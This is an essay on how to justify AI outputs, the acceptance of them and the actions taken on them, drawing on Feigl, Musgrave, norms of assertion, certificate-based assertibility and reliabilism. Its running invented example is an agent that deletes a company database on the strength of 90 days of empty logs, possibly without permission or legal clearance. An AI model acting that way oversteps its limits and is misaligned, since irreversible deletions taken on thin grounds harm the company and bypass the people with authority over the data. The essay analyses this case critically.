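# Judging AI claims and AI actions: what needs justification, and by which standard

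## What it means to justify a claim, an acceptance or an act

To justify something is to show that it meets a standard it ought to meet. We judge statements by evidence and truth, and we also judge conduct by other standards, such as what it achieves, whom it harms and whether the person had permission. Search engines and calculators seldom mix statements with conduct, because the software returns a result and a person decides what to do about it. Some AI systems now do both, and within one task can state something about the world, store the statement and change something because of it. People who write about such systems disagree over which of these steps needs a justification, and by what standard.

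An invented example, the database case, shows a claim, an acceptance and an act in sequence. A company finds its cloud storage bill too high and asks an AI agent to review what it stores. The agent reads 90 days of access logs for one database, finds no request from any of the company's services, and says, "No service uses this database." It records that claim in its memory and then deletes the database.

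At least three things here might need justifying. The first is the claim that no service uses the database. A claim is the content of an output that can be true or false, and an output is anything an AI system emits, from a sentence to a line of code. The second is acceptance, which means taking a claim as a premise for reasoning or action, whether or not one believes it. The agent's note to its own memory is a fair example, since later work can start from the note without going back to the logs. The third is the deletion, which is an act, meaning a change in the world or in a record that others rely on. We can't give a single answer to "Was that justified?" until we settle which of the three the question is about.

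### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, which stays on a screen until somebody uses it. An agentic system pursues a task over several steps and can change things outside the conversation. Developers build one by surrounding a model with ordinary software. The software gives the model tools and, at each step, instructions such as the task and the company's rules. It also keeps a memory, usually files or notes, and feeds parts of it back to the model later.

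A model uses a tool, which is another program, by writing a tool call. A tool call is structured output that makes other software do something, such as run a query, send a message or delete a file. The surrounding software recognises the format, runs the program and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next output, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. In the database case, the agent fetched the logs with one tool call and deleted the database with another, while "No service uses this database" was plain text. The model generated all three outputs in the same way, and the second call deleted the database only because the surrounding software ran it.

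When the software feeds the note from memory back to the model next month, the model receives the sentence without the logs it was based on, unless someone has arranged to include them.

### How the three come apart

Even if the logs are complete and the agent is right that no service uses the database, deleting it may still be wrong. Tax law may require the company to keep the records for years, or nobody with authority over the database may have given the agent permission to delete it. The deletion can also be fine when the agent's claim is false and badly supported. Suppose a customer has exercised a legal right to have her data erased, and the database's owner has told the agent to delete the database today whatever still depends on it. If the agent misreads the logs and wrongly reports that no service uses the database, that error doesn't make the deletion wrong.

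Justifying an acceptance is different from justifying a claim or an act. Good evidence on Monday that a database is unused supports that claim on Monday, but it gives much weaker support to a permanent, undated note, because another team can connect a new service on Tuesday. Acceptance can also be justified when the evidence is too thin to establish the claim. An agent drawing up a list for an engineer to check can sensibly treat a database as unused on such evidence, since the engineer will catch most of the mistakes. The same premise would be a poor basis for deleting the database.

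### Feigl: justifying by a rule and justifying the rule

The philosopher Herbert Feigl distinguished two kinds of justification, which he called validation and vindication. *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (Salmon, 1957) defines both. Validating an inference means showing that an accepted rule governs it, and validating a rule means deriving it from other accepted rules or principles. Vindicating a decision, policy or act means showing that it is well adapted to a certain end.

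Validation eventually runs out of principles to cite. Feigl's *De principiis non disputandum…?* (1981), first published in 1950, opens by observing that arguments tend to move from specific issues to more general ones and usually stop at principles that seem indisputable, at least to the people who invoke them. An engineer defending the agent's claim might point to the empty logs. If a colleague asks why empty logs are enough, she can cite a company rule that a database with no recorded request for 90 days counts as unused. If he asks why the company has that rule, she may have no further rule to cite. She can still explain what the rule is for, which is vindication rather than validation.

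Her answer may depend on what the rule is used for, even though the claim has the same validation in either case. Using the rule to list candidates for human review seems sensible, because it picks out most dead databases and a wrong entry wastes a few minutes of an engineer's time. Using it to trigger deletion is much harder to defend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Feigl* records that Feigl also called validation *justificatio cognitionis*, the justification of knowledge, and vindication *justificatio actionis*, the justification of action. These names can mislead, because Feigl did not limit validation to factual claims. He thought one could validate a specific moral norm by showing that it accords with the supreme norms of an ethical system, and that only the system itself needed vindicating, by appeal to human needs and interests. *Validation and Vindication* (Feigl,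 1981) includes a schematic dialogue that illustrates how moral arguments move up to higher norms. So one can validate the deletion by checking it against company policy, and separately ask whether the policy serves its purpose.

The distinction mattered most in the debate over induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. David Hume had argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can prove such inferences will go on succeeding. In the twentieth, P. F. Strawson held that asking for a justification of induction as a whole makes no sense, because justifying an inference means showing that it fits accepted rules, and anyone who asks for this justification has put all the relevant rules in doubt. Salmon, borrowing Feigl's terms, replied that Strawson had shown only that nobody can validate induction in general, and that somebody might still vindicate it.

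Hans Reichenbach's version of the attempt uses a simple rule. If an event has occurred m times in n observations, we estimate its long-run frequency as m/n. There is no guarantee that the frequency will approach a limit, but if it approaches some limit p, then by the definition of a limit, m/n will eventually stay within any given margin of error of p. Persistent use of the rule must therefore succeed if there is a limit. A counter-inductive rule, whose estimate rises as the observed frequency falls, has no such guarantee. Salmon's general principle is that a rule is justified if it would yield true conclusions in every situation in which some rival would. Clairvoyance is not a counterexample, because if it worked, we could discover that by induction.

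This guarantee is weak because it sets no point by which induction must succeed, and m/n may still be far from p after any given number of observations. Kading (1959), in *Concerning Mr. Feigl's “Vindication” of Induction*, pointed out that Feigl himself had called this kind of vindication "trivial", despite the space he gave it.

According to Feigl (1961), in *On the Vindication of Induction*, vindication applies to actions, and ordinary vindications already rely on inductive evidence. His example is a prospector, who needs some reason to expect gold where he is looking; without one, his belief is wishful thinking. Deleting a database is an ordinary case in this sense. The act needs both a purpose and supported claims about whether it will serve that purpose. Even the legally required erasure rested on claims, though different ones: that the customer had the right to it and that the owner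 had ordered it.

### Musgrave: reasons for a claim and reasons for believing it

Feigl separates what a rule licenses from the decision to adopt the rule. Alan Musgrave separates a belief, meaning the thing believed, from the act of believing it. Musgrave's *Responses* (2006) defends critical rationalism, a position he learned from Karl Popper, which holds that the best way to understand the world is to propose views and then try to criticise them. If people try to show that a view is false and fail, they have not shown that it is true, but Musgrave thinks they have gained a reason to think it true for the time being.

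Musgrave gives everyday examples of reasonable false beliefs. If parents tell their children about Santa Claus, it is reasonable for the children to believe in him and to leave him supper in the hearth. Someone who mistakes a thrown stuffed pigeon for an owl flying past has a false belief, but it was reasonable to form if they had no reason to suspect a trick. Musgrave says that when the truth comes out, we should call the earlier belief false without saying it was unreasonable to have held it.

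Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, takes Musgrave's side on this point. Propositions are true or false, and people's attitudes towards them are reasonable or unreasonable, whether the proposition is true or false. Schramm therefore considers it a category mistake to call a proposition itself justified. The usage is probably too common to give up, but "a justified claim" should be understood as a claim that the available evidence supports.

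Musgrave holds that someone who is in a position to question what she hears, but declines to, does not believe it reasonably. He had once proposed that people should trust what others tell them unless they have a specific reason not to, but he conceded Colin Cheyne's objection that this makes beliefs reasonable so long as one refrains from criticising them. The same complaint seems to apply to an agent that could have opened the company's job scheduler but looked only at the access logs.

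The main objection to Musgrave is that a reason for believing something has to bear on whether it is true. To believe something is to think it true, so a consideration that leaves its truth just as doubtful does not seem to be a reason to believe it. Howard Sankey, one of the critics Musgrave was answering, argued that if surviving criticism does not imply that a theory is true, then it does not imply that anyone should accept the theory as true either.

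Musgrave calls the assumption behind this "justificationism" and rejects it. He thinks Sankey confuses why theories that survive criticism are true with why it is rational to believe them, and that critical rationalism tries to answer only the second question. Anyone who insists on showing that the belief is true must appeal to something else, then show that to be true as well, and so on until the regress stops at supposedly certain first principles or ends in scepticism. Likewise, he holds that nobody has to prove a method reliable before adopting it, but that anyone who learns that it is unreliable must give it up.

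This answers the demand for proof. It is a weaker answer to a modest version of the objection, which requires only that the reason make the claim more probable. Schramm argues that critical rationalism either offers no solution to the problem of induction or turns out to be a version of what he calls "Good Old Induction", and he counts Musgrave's version as induction. The database case supports Schramm. A fruitless search through the logs presumably counts as evidence because a service in regular use would have left a trace. Musgrave discusses Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests, in which a test is severe if its outcome would be highly improbable were the hypothesis false. He doubts that her account applies to large-scale theories, but a claim about one database is small. By Mayo's measure, finding no use in 90 days of logs is a severe test of the claim that no hourly service uses the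 database, provided the logs are complete. It hardly tests whether a year-end accounting job uses the database, because most 90-day windows would show no trace of such a job.

So the more the reason for believing a claim bears on whether the claim is true, the stronger that reason is, as the objectors said. Musgrave is still right that we can judge the believer and the claim differently. An agent that looked everywhere it could may have reached a reasonable conclusion that was wrong.

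Sepetyi (2020), in *Non-justificationism and the negativist legend about Karl Popper’s philosophy*, raises a different difficulty, an infinite regress of criticisers. Criticism has to start from other positions. If those positions are rational only when they have best survived scrutiny, they need further positions to test them, and so on. Musgrave can appeal here to perception and testimony, which he treats as giving people reasonable starting points without argument, so long as nothing tells against them. Sepetyi suggests that a rational discussion rests on positions that people accept for the purposes of the argument, without justifying them but leaving them open to revision.

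### Believing and accepting

*An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), by L. Jonathan Cohen, distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it for a purpose. Musgrave treats forming a belief as an action that a person performs, but Cohen thought that belief is not up to us in that way. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when the matter comes up, and people don't choose such feelings; nobody can decide to believe that it is raining. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do, which a person can do at will. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent, and build the whole case on it, while privately believing the opposite.

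It is fair to ask the lawyer why she adopted her policy, but asking why a feeling came over her is a different sort of question. The contrast is also useful with machines. Philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything, but it is easier to investigate whether an agent uses a claim as a premise, because an engineer can read the agent's memory and see which claims its later steps rely on. Cohen was writing about people, who choose their policies, and it is far from obvious that an agent writes a note to memory voluntarily in his sense. The part of his account that still applies to agents is the role a claim plays in later reasoning.

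Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), argued that acceptance varies with context in a way that belief does not. He imagines owning a chair and a two-storey ladder that he thinks are equally likely to be in good condition, so he would bet on either at the same odds. He takes the chair's good condition for granted when he is about to use it, but he doesn't do the same with the ladder, because being wrong about the ladder would be worse.

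The agent's note does poorly by this standard. "No service uses this database" may have been a fair premise for a storage review, but the note leaves out that context and the logs, so the next reader will use the claim as a premise for any purpose. The agent could have written that no request appeared in 90 days and that the review therefore treated the database as unused, which would have kept the premise tied to its purpose.

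### Having a justification, giving one and relying on it

Whether a belief or an act is justified is separate from whether anyone has given a justification for it. The children in Musgrave's example are reasonable to believe their parents, even though they could not argue the point with a sceptic. Musgrave uses the word "logomania" for the view that every reasonable belief must come by reasoning from other reasonable beliefs. He thinks this view leads straight to irrationalism, since reasoning has to start somewhere. Similarly, an agent might delete a database on excellent grounds and with full permission but print no explanation, or it might print a lucid explanation of a deletion for which there were no good grounds.

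Having good reasons for a belief or act is also different from believing or acting because of them. Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief or act and the reasons for which someone actually held or did it. They say that a person who has good reasons for a belief has propositional justification, and that one who holds the belief on the basis of those reasons also has doxastic justification.

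Suppose the agent read the logs and they supported its claim, but it wrote the sentence and the deletion call only because the database was called "old_test". The agent did not base its conclusion on the logs, and would also have deleted a busy database with the same name. Musgrave holds that reasons for actions are causes of them, and that a proposition by itself causes nothing. On that view, the 90 empty days were a reason for the deletion only if the agent's reading of them helped cause it. If the agent later cites the logs to explain the deletion, its explanation can be accurate about the evidence but wrong about what caused the deletion.

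## The view that outputs should be judged as claims

On one view, we should judge an AI agent that says "No service uses this database" by whether it is right about the logs, even if something else led it to delete the database. On this view, we should hold the sentence to the standard we would apply if an engineer had asserted it, whatever process produced it.

One reason to judge outputs as claims is that readers rely on them. An engineer who reads an AI's statement in a report will probably believe it and plan around it, and if it is false, it misleads her as much as the same statement from a colleague would. She can check it against the logs without knowing how the model works or settling whether a machine can assert anything at all, which philosophers dispute. Catching a false claim early can also stop a bad tool call, because an agent's later steps build on what it wrote earlier.

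### Users already treat outputs as testimony

People may have adopted this standard without deciding to. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) starts from a distinction between an informant and a mere source of information, which the philosopher Edward Craig drew and Miranda Fricker developed. A thermometer is a mere source. We check whether it is accurate, but we don't argue with it or ask whether it is honest. An informant is a speaker whose word we can question, trust or reject.

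Petruzella argues that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants. They judge whether an answer is true and object when it seems wrong. If the chatbot replies that it was mistaken, they take this as a correction and not just as more text. They rely on its answers to form beliefs and make decisions, and they get frustrated when it is evasive or contradicts itself.

Petruzella argues that people who use an output as evidence have already given it a standing in their reasoning, so they need a principled reason to apply the usual standards in one domain and drop them in another. This is his reply to the possible objection that treating outputs as claims is only a convenient habit, like pleading with a car that won't start, and commits nobody to anything. If the whole exchange is pretence, he thinks we should ask why we continue it.

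Petruzella's own target is users who accept a chatbot's word about history or law but dismiss whatever it says about its inner states. He thinks they have no good reason to treat the two differently. His evidence comes from introspection, product design and familiar behaviour such as arguing with chatbots, and he doesn't present it as formal social science. Users could also be consistent by treating every output as an instrument reading, as he accepts some researchers and developers do, so his argument applies to people who already rely on outputs as testimony. It applies less easily to the agent's note to its own memory, since no one is there to challenge the note before the next step uses it. That may be a reason to set a standard for the note before the agent writes it.

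### Truth, reasonable belief or knowledge

A norm of assertion is a rule about what evidence or knowledge a speaker must have to assert something properly. Philosophers have proposed several such norms and test them mainly against how people ordinarily talk.

The truth norm is the least demanding in one respect, because it allows people to assert only what is true but doesn't require them to know it. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that this norm, together with the conversational norms that govern all speech, explains the data better than a knowledge requirement does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* explains that he relies on predictions, which often seem acceptable even though the speaker can't know that they will come true. Lottery tickets are a difficulty for him. Before the draw, "Your ticket will lose" is very probably true, but many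 people think that nobody should flatly say it. If the ticket does lose, the sentence meets the truth norm, so Weiner has to use other rules of conversation to explain why saying it is improper. An agent would also meet the truth norm itself if it reported, without opening the logs, that no service used the database and happened to be right.

Other philosophers judge an assertion by the speaker's evidence. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, proposes that an assertion is proper only if it is reasonable for the speaker to believe it, and related norms require a justified belief. These norms are attractive because someone who speaks on excellent evidence doesn't seem to have done anything wrong if bad luck makes her claim false. But suppose an engineer reads a log that a hidden fault has cut short, and she reports that no service uses the database when one does. Her report was reasonable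 but false, and she would withdraw it as soon as she learned of the fault. Anyone who defends a norm that requires only reasonableness has to explain what was wrong with the report.

According to Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, one must assert something only if one knows it. This explains why the engineer should not have made her report, and why "Your ticket will lose" seems improper, assuming that nobody knows which tickets will lose. *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (Turri 2016) collects further evidence from conversation. "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to most assertions, even when the speaker has said nothing about knowing. When Turri said during a drive to the hospital that they would arrive in ten minutes, his two-year-old daughter asked how he knew. Similarly, we can answer "What time is it?" with "I don't know", although the question was about the time and not about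 us. "The match is today, but I don't know whether it is" sounds inconsistent, although both halves could be true. Turri's explanation is that anyone who asserts that the match is today represents herself as knowing it, which the second half denies.

*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst 2021) argues that proper assertion requires much less than knowledge. Mandelkern and Dorst imagine a game-show contestant who says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War started. The host tells her to guess, and she answers, "The war started in 1760." They think this is a fine thing to say, even though everyone has just heard that she doesn't know. The war began in 1756, so if they are right, the case also counts against the truth norm. They also doubt the usual judgment about lotteries. If Miriam has bought one of 2,000 tickets instead of saving for retirement, her friend can reasonably tell her,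 "You're not going to win the lottery!"

Defenders of the knowledge norm often say that a speaker who reasonably but wrongly thought she knew has broken the norm but has a good excuse. That could cover the engineer with the faulty log, but not the contestant, who never thought she knew. Defenders could instead say that the contestant was guessing, not asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that nobody has given an independent test for separating assertions from guesses, so defenders can't just assume the distinction to save the norm.

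The contestant's answer seems harmless because her audience knows how little supports it. The reader of a storage report has no such warning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, several philosophers hold that the standard varies with context. On Sanford Goldberg's version, it depends partly on what the participants can reasonably take each other to need and expect. This view suits AI outputs quite well. "No service uses this database" might pass as a guess between two engineers at lunch, but in a report that others will rely on, it needs better support or a visible hedge. None of these norms is absolute. Kvanvig observes in *Norms of Assertion* that all sides would accept breaking one to save a life.

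### Whether a system without beliefs could meet a norm

On the usual account, knowing something involves believing it. If language models have no beliefs, nothing they write can satisfy the knowledge norm, or a norm that requires justified belief, however good the evidence for it is.

Lackey's cases of "selfless assertion" suggest a way round this. In one, Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher, rejects evolution because of her faith. But she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks a teacher has a duty to present what the evidence supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey judges the assertion proper, even though Stella neither believes nor knows it, because it would be reasonable for her to believe it.

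Stella's case shows at most that a speaker need not believe the particular claim she asserts. She has many other beliefs, including that the evidence for evolution is strong, and she makes her assertion because of that evidence. A system with no beliefs at all is a harder case. It is also unclear what it would mean for a claim to be reasonable for such a system to believe. We could drop the reference to belief and ask whether the evidence available to the system supports the claim, but that would change Lackey's norm.

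*Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge* (2017), by contrast, holds that the norm for informative assertion depends on what the speaker helps her audience to believe. She need not believe the claim herself, and it need not even be reasonable for her to believe it. By that kind of standard, we could judge the agent's sentence by what it does for the engineer who reads it. A bare "No service uses this database" gives her a conclusion but no way to tell how far to trust it.

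### The Brouwerian assertibility constraint

*Upholding Epistemic Agency* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a rule that would give the reader those means. Jülich names it after L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism. Brouwer held that we may assert that a number with a certain property exists only if we have a way to construct one. He also refused to assume that every mathematical statement is either true or false. If nobody can prove or refute that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, then for Brouwer the statement is not yet true or false. Jülich takes from Brouwer the demand that anyone who asserts something be able to produce a basis for it that others can check, but he doesn't adopt Brouwer's theory of truth.

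His Brouwerian assertibility constraint applies to high-stakes domains, where outputs can affect public debate or people's health, liberty or legal status. In these domains, a system may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that others can inspect and contest. Without one, it must answer "Undetermined" and explain why.

A certificate is a package of checkable information. It contains the claim and a witness, which is a finite piece of evidence that settles whether the claim meets the agreed standard. It also lists its assumptions, the cases it covers, the dates of the public record and of the system's configuration, and where everything came from. An auditor must be able to run the check, so the system's own assurance isn't enough.

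Jülich illustrates the rule with an invented chatbot that citizens ask about a minister accused of corruption over oil leases. The chatbot retrieves documents and computes a score *s* between 0 and 1 for how strongly they support the accusation. A public authority or a regulated policy, not the model, fixes a threshold τ, here 0.7. Instead of trusting a single estimate of *s*, the system computes a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound *u* for it, and then applies three rules:

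- If ℓ ≥ τ, it returns "Asserted".
- If *u* < τ, it returns "Denied".
- In every other case, it returns "Undetermined".

At first, the only evidence is press reports and anonymous allegations, and the bounds are 0.42 and 0.81. An ordinary chatbot with a single estimate of 0.73 might say that the minister was probably corrupt. A chatbot under the constraint must answer "Undetermined", because the score could lie on either side of 0.7. A congressional committee then publishes contracts and sworn testimony, and the bounds become 0.76 and 0.84. The constrained chatbot may now say that the accusation is warranted on the current record, with the certificate attached. If the committee's evidence had instead cleared the minister and moved the bounds to 0.12 and 0.29, the answer would have been "Denied".

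"Denied" could mislead readers. Under the second rule, it means only that support for the accusation falls short of 0.7. Bounds of 0.60 and 0.65 would also produce "Denied", but few readers would take a score in that range to show that the minister was innocent. Jülich stresses that the three answers concern what the system is entitled to say, not whether the accusation is true. To declare the minister innocent, the system would need a separate certificate for that claim.

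He also gives a short proof that "Undetermined" can't be optional. If a system answered yes or no to every question within its scope, with a sound certificate for each answer, it would be a procedure for deciding all those questions. Where no such procedure is available, a system that always answers yes or no must sometimes answer without a certificate.

Jülich places his constraint closer to the justification norms than to Williamson's. The system must show its grounds but doesn't have to know or believe anything, which avoids the problem that Stella only partly solved. A certified claim can still be false, and Jülich accepts that a certificate doesn't correct biased evidence or a badly chosen threshold.

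### What statistical measures can supply

Statistical measures of uncertainty can provide part of a certificate. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known answers to produce a set of possible answers for each new case. If new cases resemble the past ones, the set will include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 per cent of the time. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. In a simple version, we sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing and calculate −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share of the answers. The entropy is zero if ten answers all mean that no service uses the database, and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings.

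Jülich treats such measures as inputs to a certificate and holds that they don't by themselves entitle a system to assert anything. A conformal guarantee describes a success rate over a class of cases, so the certificate has to specify the class, and the guarantee may still fail in the case at hand. Low semantic entropy shows that the model's answers agree, but answers based on the same incomplete log can agree and still be wrong.

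The three rules assume that *s* definitely lies between the bounds. For large language models, strict methods of calculating bounds tend to give ranges too wide to settle anything, so Jülich allows conformal methods as a practical substitute. But bounds that contain the score 90 per cent of the time don't give the certainty that the rules assume.

Strict bounds would also make a system abstain often. Jülich thinks this is frequently right when errors have serious consequences, but he recognises that frustrated users might turn to less careful models. Vendors could also manipulate how often their systems abstain by changing the scope or the computing budget, so he wants outsiders to be able to audit both.

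### Testing the agent's sentence

A storage review may not be high-stakes in Jülich's sense, but his rule for searches that find nothing fits the database case closely. In his example, a system searches an official registry and finds no record of a bribery conviction. The system may deny that there is a conviction only if its certificate establishes that the registry is complete for the relevant people, places and dates. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined".

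The agent could easily certify the modest claim that the access logs contain no request from a company service in the past 90 days. It could attach the query, the dates and a checksum that would reveal any later change to the log file. Jülich accepts that simple record lookups like this may need no numerical score.

The claim "No service uses this database" needs much more support. The certificate would have to show that every service's requests appear in these logs and that 90 days is long enough to reveal every continuing use. If a year-end accounting job uses the database, 90 days is too short. So the agent should report the empty logs, mark the broader claim "Undetermined" and explain that the logs don't cover enough time. It could add that checking the company's job scheduler might settle the question. This answer is right whether or not a year-end job exists. The truth norm gives the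 agent less guidance, because whether its sentence complies depends on a fact it hasn't established.

The certificate's dates would also help with the agent's undated memory note by showing later readers when the claim needs a new certificate.

### What a supported claim leaves open

Even if the agent checks the scheduler, confirms that the logs are complete and obtains a proper certificate for its claim that no service uses the database, deleting the database may still be unlawful or unauthorised. The certificate covers only that claim, and justifying the deletion requires other premises too.

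Many outputs also make no claim. The tool call that deletes the database is neither true nor false, so nobody can know it or reasonably believe it, and the norms of assertion don't apply to it. An agent could follow Jülich's constraint in everything it said, answering "Undetermined" when asked whether any service used the database, and still delete the database.

Someone who wants to judge outputs as claims can reply that every such command presupposes claims we can check. Deleting the database to save money makes sense only if the command targets the right database, no service uses it, no law requires the company to keep it, and the agent has permission to delete it. The surrounding software could block the command until the agent produced a certificate for each claim. These certificates would cover the legal and permission questions that the agent's original sentence left out.

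The reply is good when somebody has worked out which claims to check, but we can't identify them from the command alone. We also need to know what the deletion is for. When the owner orders the deletion to honour a customer's right to erasure, the agent sends the same command, but it no longer matters whether a service uses the database.

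## The view that the decision to accept an output needs the justification

Whether it matters that a service uses the database depends on what someone plans to do with the database, and the agent's sentence, "No service uses this database", doesn't specify that. Some philosophers and engineers therefore think the decision to use the sentence as a premise needs the justification. An engineer might make that decision, or a company might make it in a written rule. A later step of the same agent might also make it by reading the note in memory and relying on it.

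The same output can be safe for one user to accept and unsafe for another, which is one argument for requiring justification for the decision to accept it rather than for the output itself. An engineer who knows that all the company's jobs run at least once a month has good reason to accept the sentence after 90 empty days. A contractor who knows nothing about the jobs has less reason, and the agent's run next month, which will have only the note, has even less. Since the sentence is the same in each case, the difference must come from the information available to each user.

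This view also avoids the puzzle of how a system without beliefs could meet a norm of assertion. The engineer has beliefs, and an agent can accept a claim, in roughly Cohen's sense, without having beliefs. The view applies to outputs that aren't assertions, too. If a system returns a score of 0.8 for how likely a database is to be unused, someone still has to decide whether to treat the database as unused.

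Many people who must decide whether to accept an output had no part in producing it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, ask when a patient, student, manager or regulator can reasonably accept a prediction that someone else made with an AI system's help. These people can't redo the work, so they need some other justification for accepting the result.

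### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Even an expert can seldom retrace how a model produced its output. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, discuss the same difficulty with computer simulations, using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's term "epistemic opacity". On their reading, a process is opaque to someone who can't access and check every step of its justification. If we had to check every step before accepting a result, we could accept very little of what large computers produce.

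Their way out builds on process reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed. It makes the justification of a belief depend on the process that caused it:

If S's belief that *p* results from *m*, and *m* is a reliable process, then S's belief that *p* is justified.

S is a person and *p* is any claim that can be true or false. A process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, so one true belief isn't enough to make it reliable. Goldman compares it to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup and you still have the machine, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too. A good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives you no reason to expect another. The theory is a form of externalism, so S need not know that the process is reliable or be able to say how it works.

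Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. In it, *m* is a reliable computer simulation and *p* is a claim about its results, though they think much of the account extends to other uses of computers. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the mathematical model, and validation compares the results with the world.
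- Robustness analysis checks whether several different models of the same thing give the same result.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows which methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge comes from the people who build and run the simulation. Durán and Formanek think it is rather weak by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Validating the storage agent would mean running it on databases whose use the engineers already know. A robustness test could compare several models' answers to the same question.

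Durán and Formanek add a demand that ordinary process reliabilism rejects. A researcher who relies on a verification method must also have reasons to think it is reliable. Their example is a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random distribution of people. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. This demand leads to a chain of reliable processes, and they say they can't tell where it ends. The engineer was in the same position when she ran out of rules to cite for her 90-day test.

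### When high accuracy isn't enough

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. They cover an algorithm's technical performance, its fit with the relevant scientific concepts and expertise, and the testing and debate through which communities accept or reject it.

His main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95 per cent of the time, but the figure is actually the chance that it ranks a random "criminal" photo above a random "non-criminal" one. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and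 retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the original photos.

Durán still holds that the network's output does not justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had only facial features as input.

The example is awkward for a reliabilist. If an algorithm is reliable whenever most of its outputs are true, the network was reliable on those photos, and Durán has to explain what the other indicators add. They might be evidence of how the network would perform on new faces. This fits his preference for defining reliability by what an algorithm would do over an appropriate range of cases, not just by its track record. Or they might be separate requirements, in which case justification takes more than reliability. His definition requires both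 mostly true outputs and the use of the indicators, and it fits either reading. The first seems more useful to the engineer, because it directs her to find out whether the agent's good results would carry over to the database in front of her.

### Reliable information without understanding

Reliabilism lets the engineer accept the agent's sentence without understanding why it is true. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks this standard is good enough for passing information on but not for producing knowledge. Hila defends a form of internalism, on which knowing something requires access to the reasons for it. For example, someone can accept that there are transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, because mathematicians have a reliable proof. Only someone who follows the proof has what Hila calls reflective knowledge.

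On Hila's account, a language model is always in the position of the person who hasn't followed the proof. It can reliably pass on information that people established by reflection, but it has no reflective justification of its own. Hila warns that reliable answers remove people's incentive to understand. If enough professionals accept the answers and stop learning the grounds for them, fewer will be able to produce reflective knowledge or do the checking their jobs require.

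Hila accepts that people have limited time and information and must rely on one another, so not everyone has to check everything. When we can't evaluate the grounds for a claim, we should evaluate the reliability of its source, and we should take the most care within our own field. So a finance manager could accept the storage report because the company has tested the agent, but an engineer responsible for the databases should look at the logs.

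Hila's premise that language models don't understand what they produce is disputed. The claim that models only transmit what people have already established also fits the database case poorly, because nobody had worked out beforehand that no service used the database. The agent drew that conclusion from the logs. Its ability to draw such conclusions needs to be tested separately, since we could learn little about it from a good record of repeating textbook facts.

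### Why an average can mislead

Suppose the company runs such a test on 1,000 databases whose use it already knows. Of these, 900 are ordinary and 100 belong to the finance department, where some jobs run only once a year. The agent is right about 891 of the ordinary databases and 59 of the finance ones.

| Databases | Right | Tested | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 891 | 900 | 99% |
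| Finance | 59 | 100 | 59% |
| All | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |

An engineer who accepts a claim about a finance database because the agent is "95 per cent reliable" is relying on a process that is right only 59 per cent of the time for finance databases. Those databases account for 41 of the agent's 50 mistakes. The average also depends on how many of the databases belong to finance. If half did, the same agent would be right about 79 per cent of the time.

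Her database belongs to many classes besides finance databases. It may be less than a year old, for example, and have "test" in its name. The agent may have a different success rate for each class, so the figure for finance databases isn't clearly the one to use. This is the reference class problem: the probability we give a single case depends on which class we put it in, and the facts of the case don't determine which class to use. Process reliabilists face this problem whenever they call a process reliable, because reliability is how often a process gives true results in a stated class of cases.

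Narrower classes are usually more relevant but contain fewer cases. With 59 right out of 100, the agent's long-run rate for finance databases could easily be anywhere from about 49 to 69 per cent. The narrowest class contains only the engineer's own database. The agent's success rate there is either 0 or 100 per cent, and she can't tell which without already knowing the answer. Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do when the database is both new and a finance database, and the agent does well on new databases but badly on finance ones.

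The engineer also has to be able to recognise the class before she decides. "Databases with a year-end job" would be the ideal class, but if she already knew that her database had such a job, she wouldn't need the agent. The department's name on the database is a rougher guide, but she can read it in advance.

Ferrario and colleagues find a similar weakness in a popular measure of teamwork between people and AI. A team achieves "complementarity" on a set of cases if it makes less error than either the person or the AI alone. They point out that a gain over the whole set can hide failures in a subgroup. No one can calculate the measure until the right answers are known, so the engineer can't use it to decide whether to accept today's output. Ferrario and colleagues treat past complementarity as one indicator that the process is reliable, and by "reliable" they describe the repeated process,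 not any single use of it.

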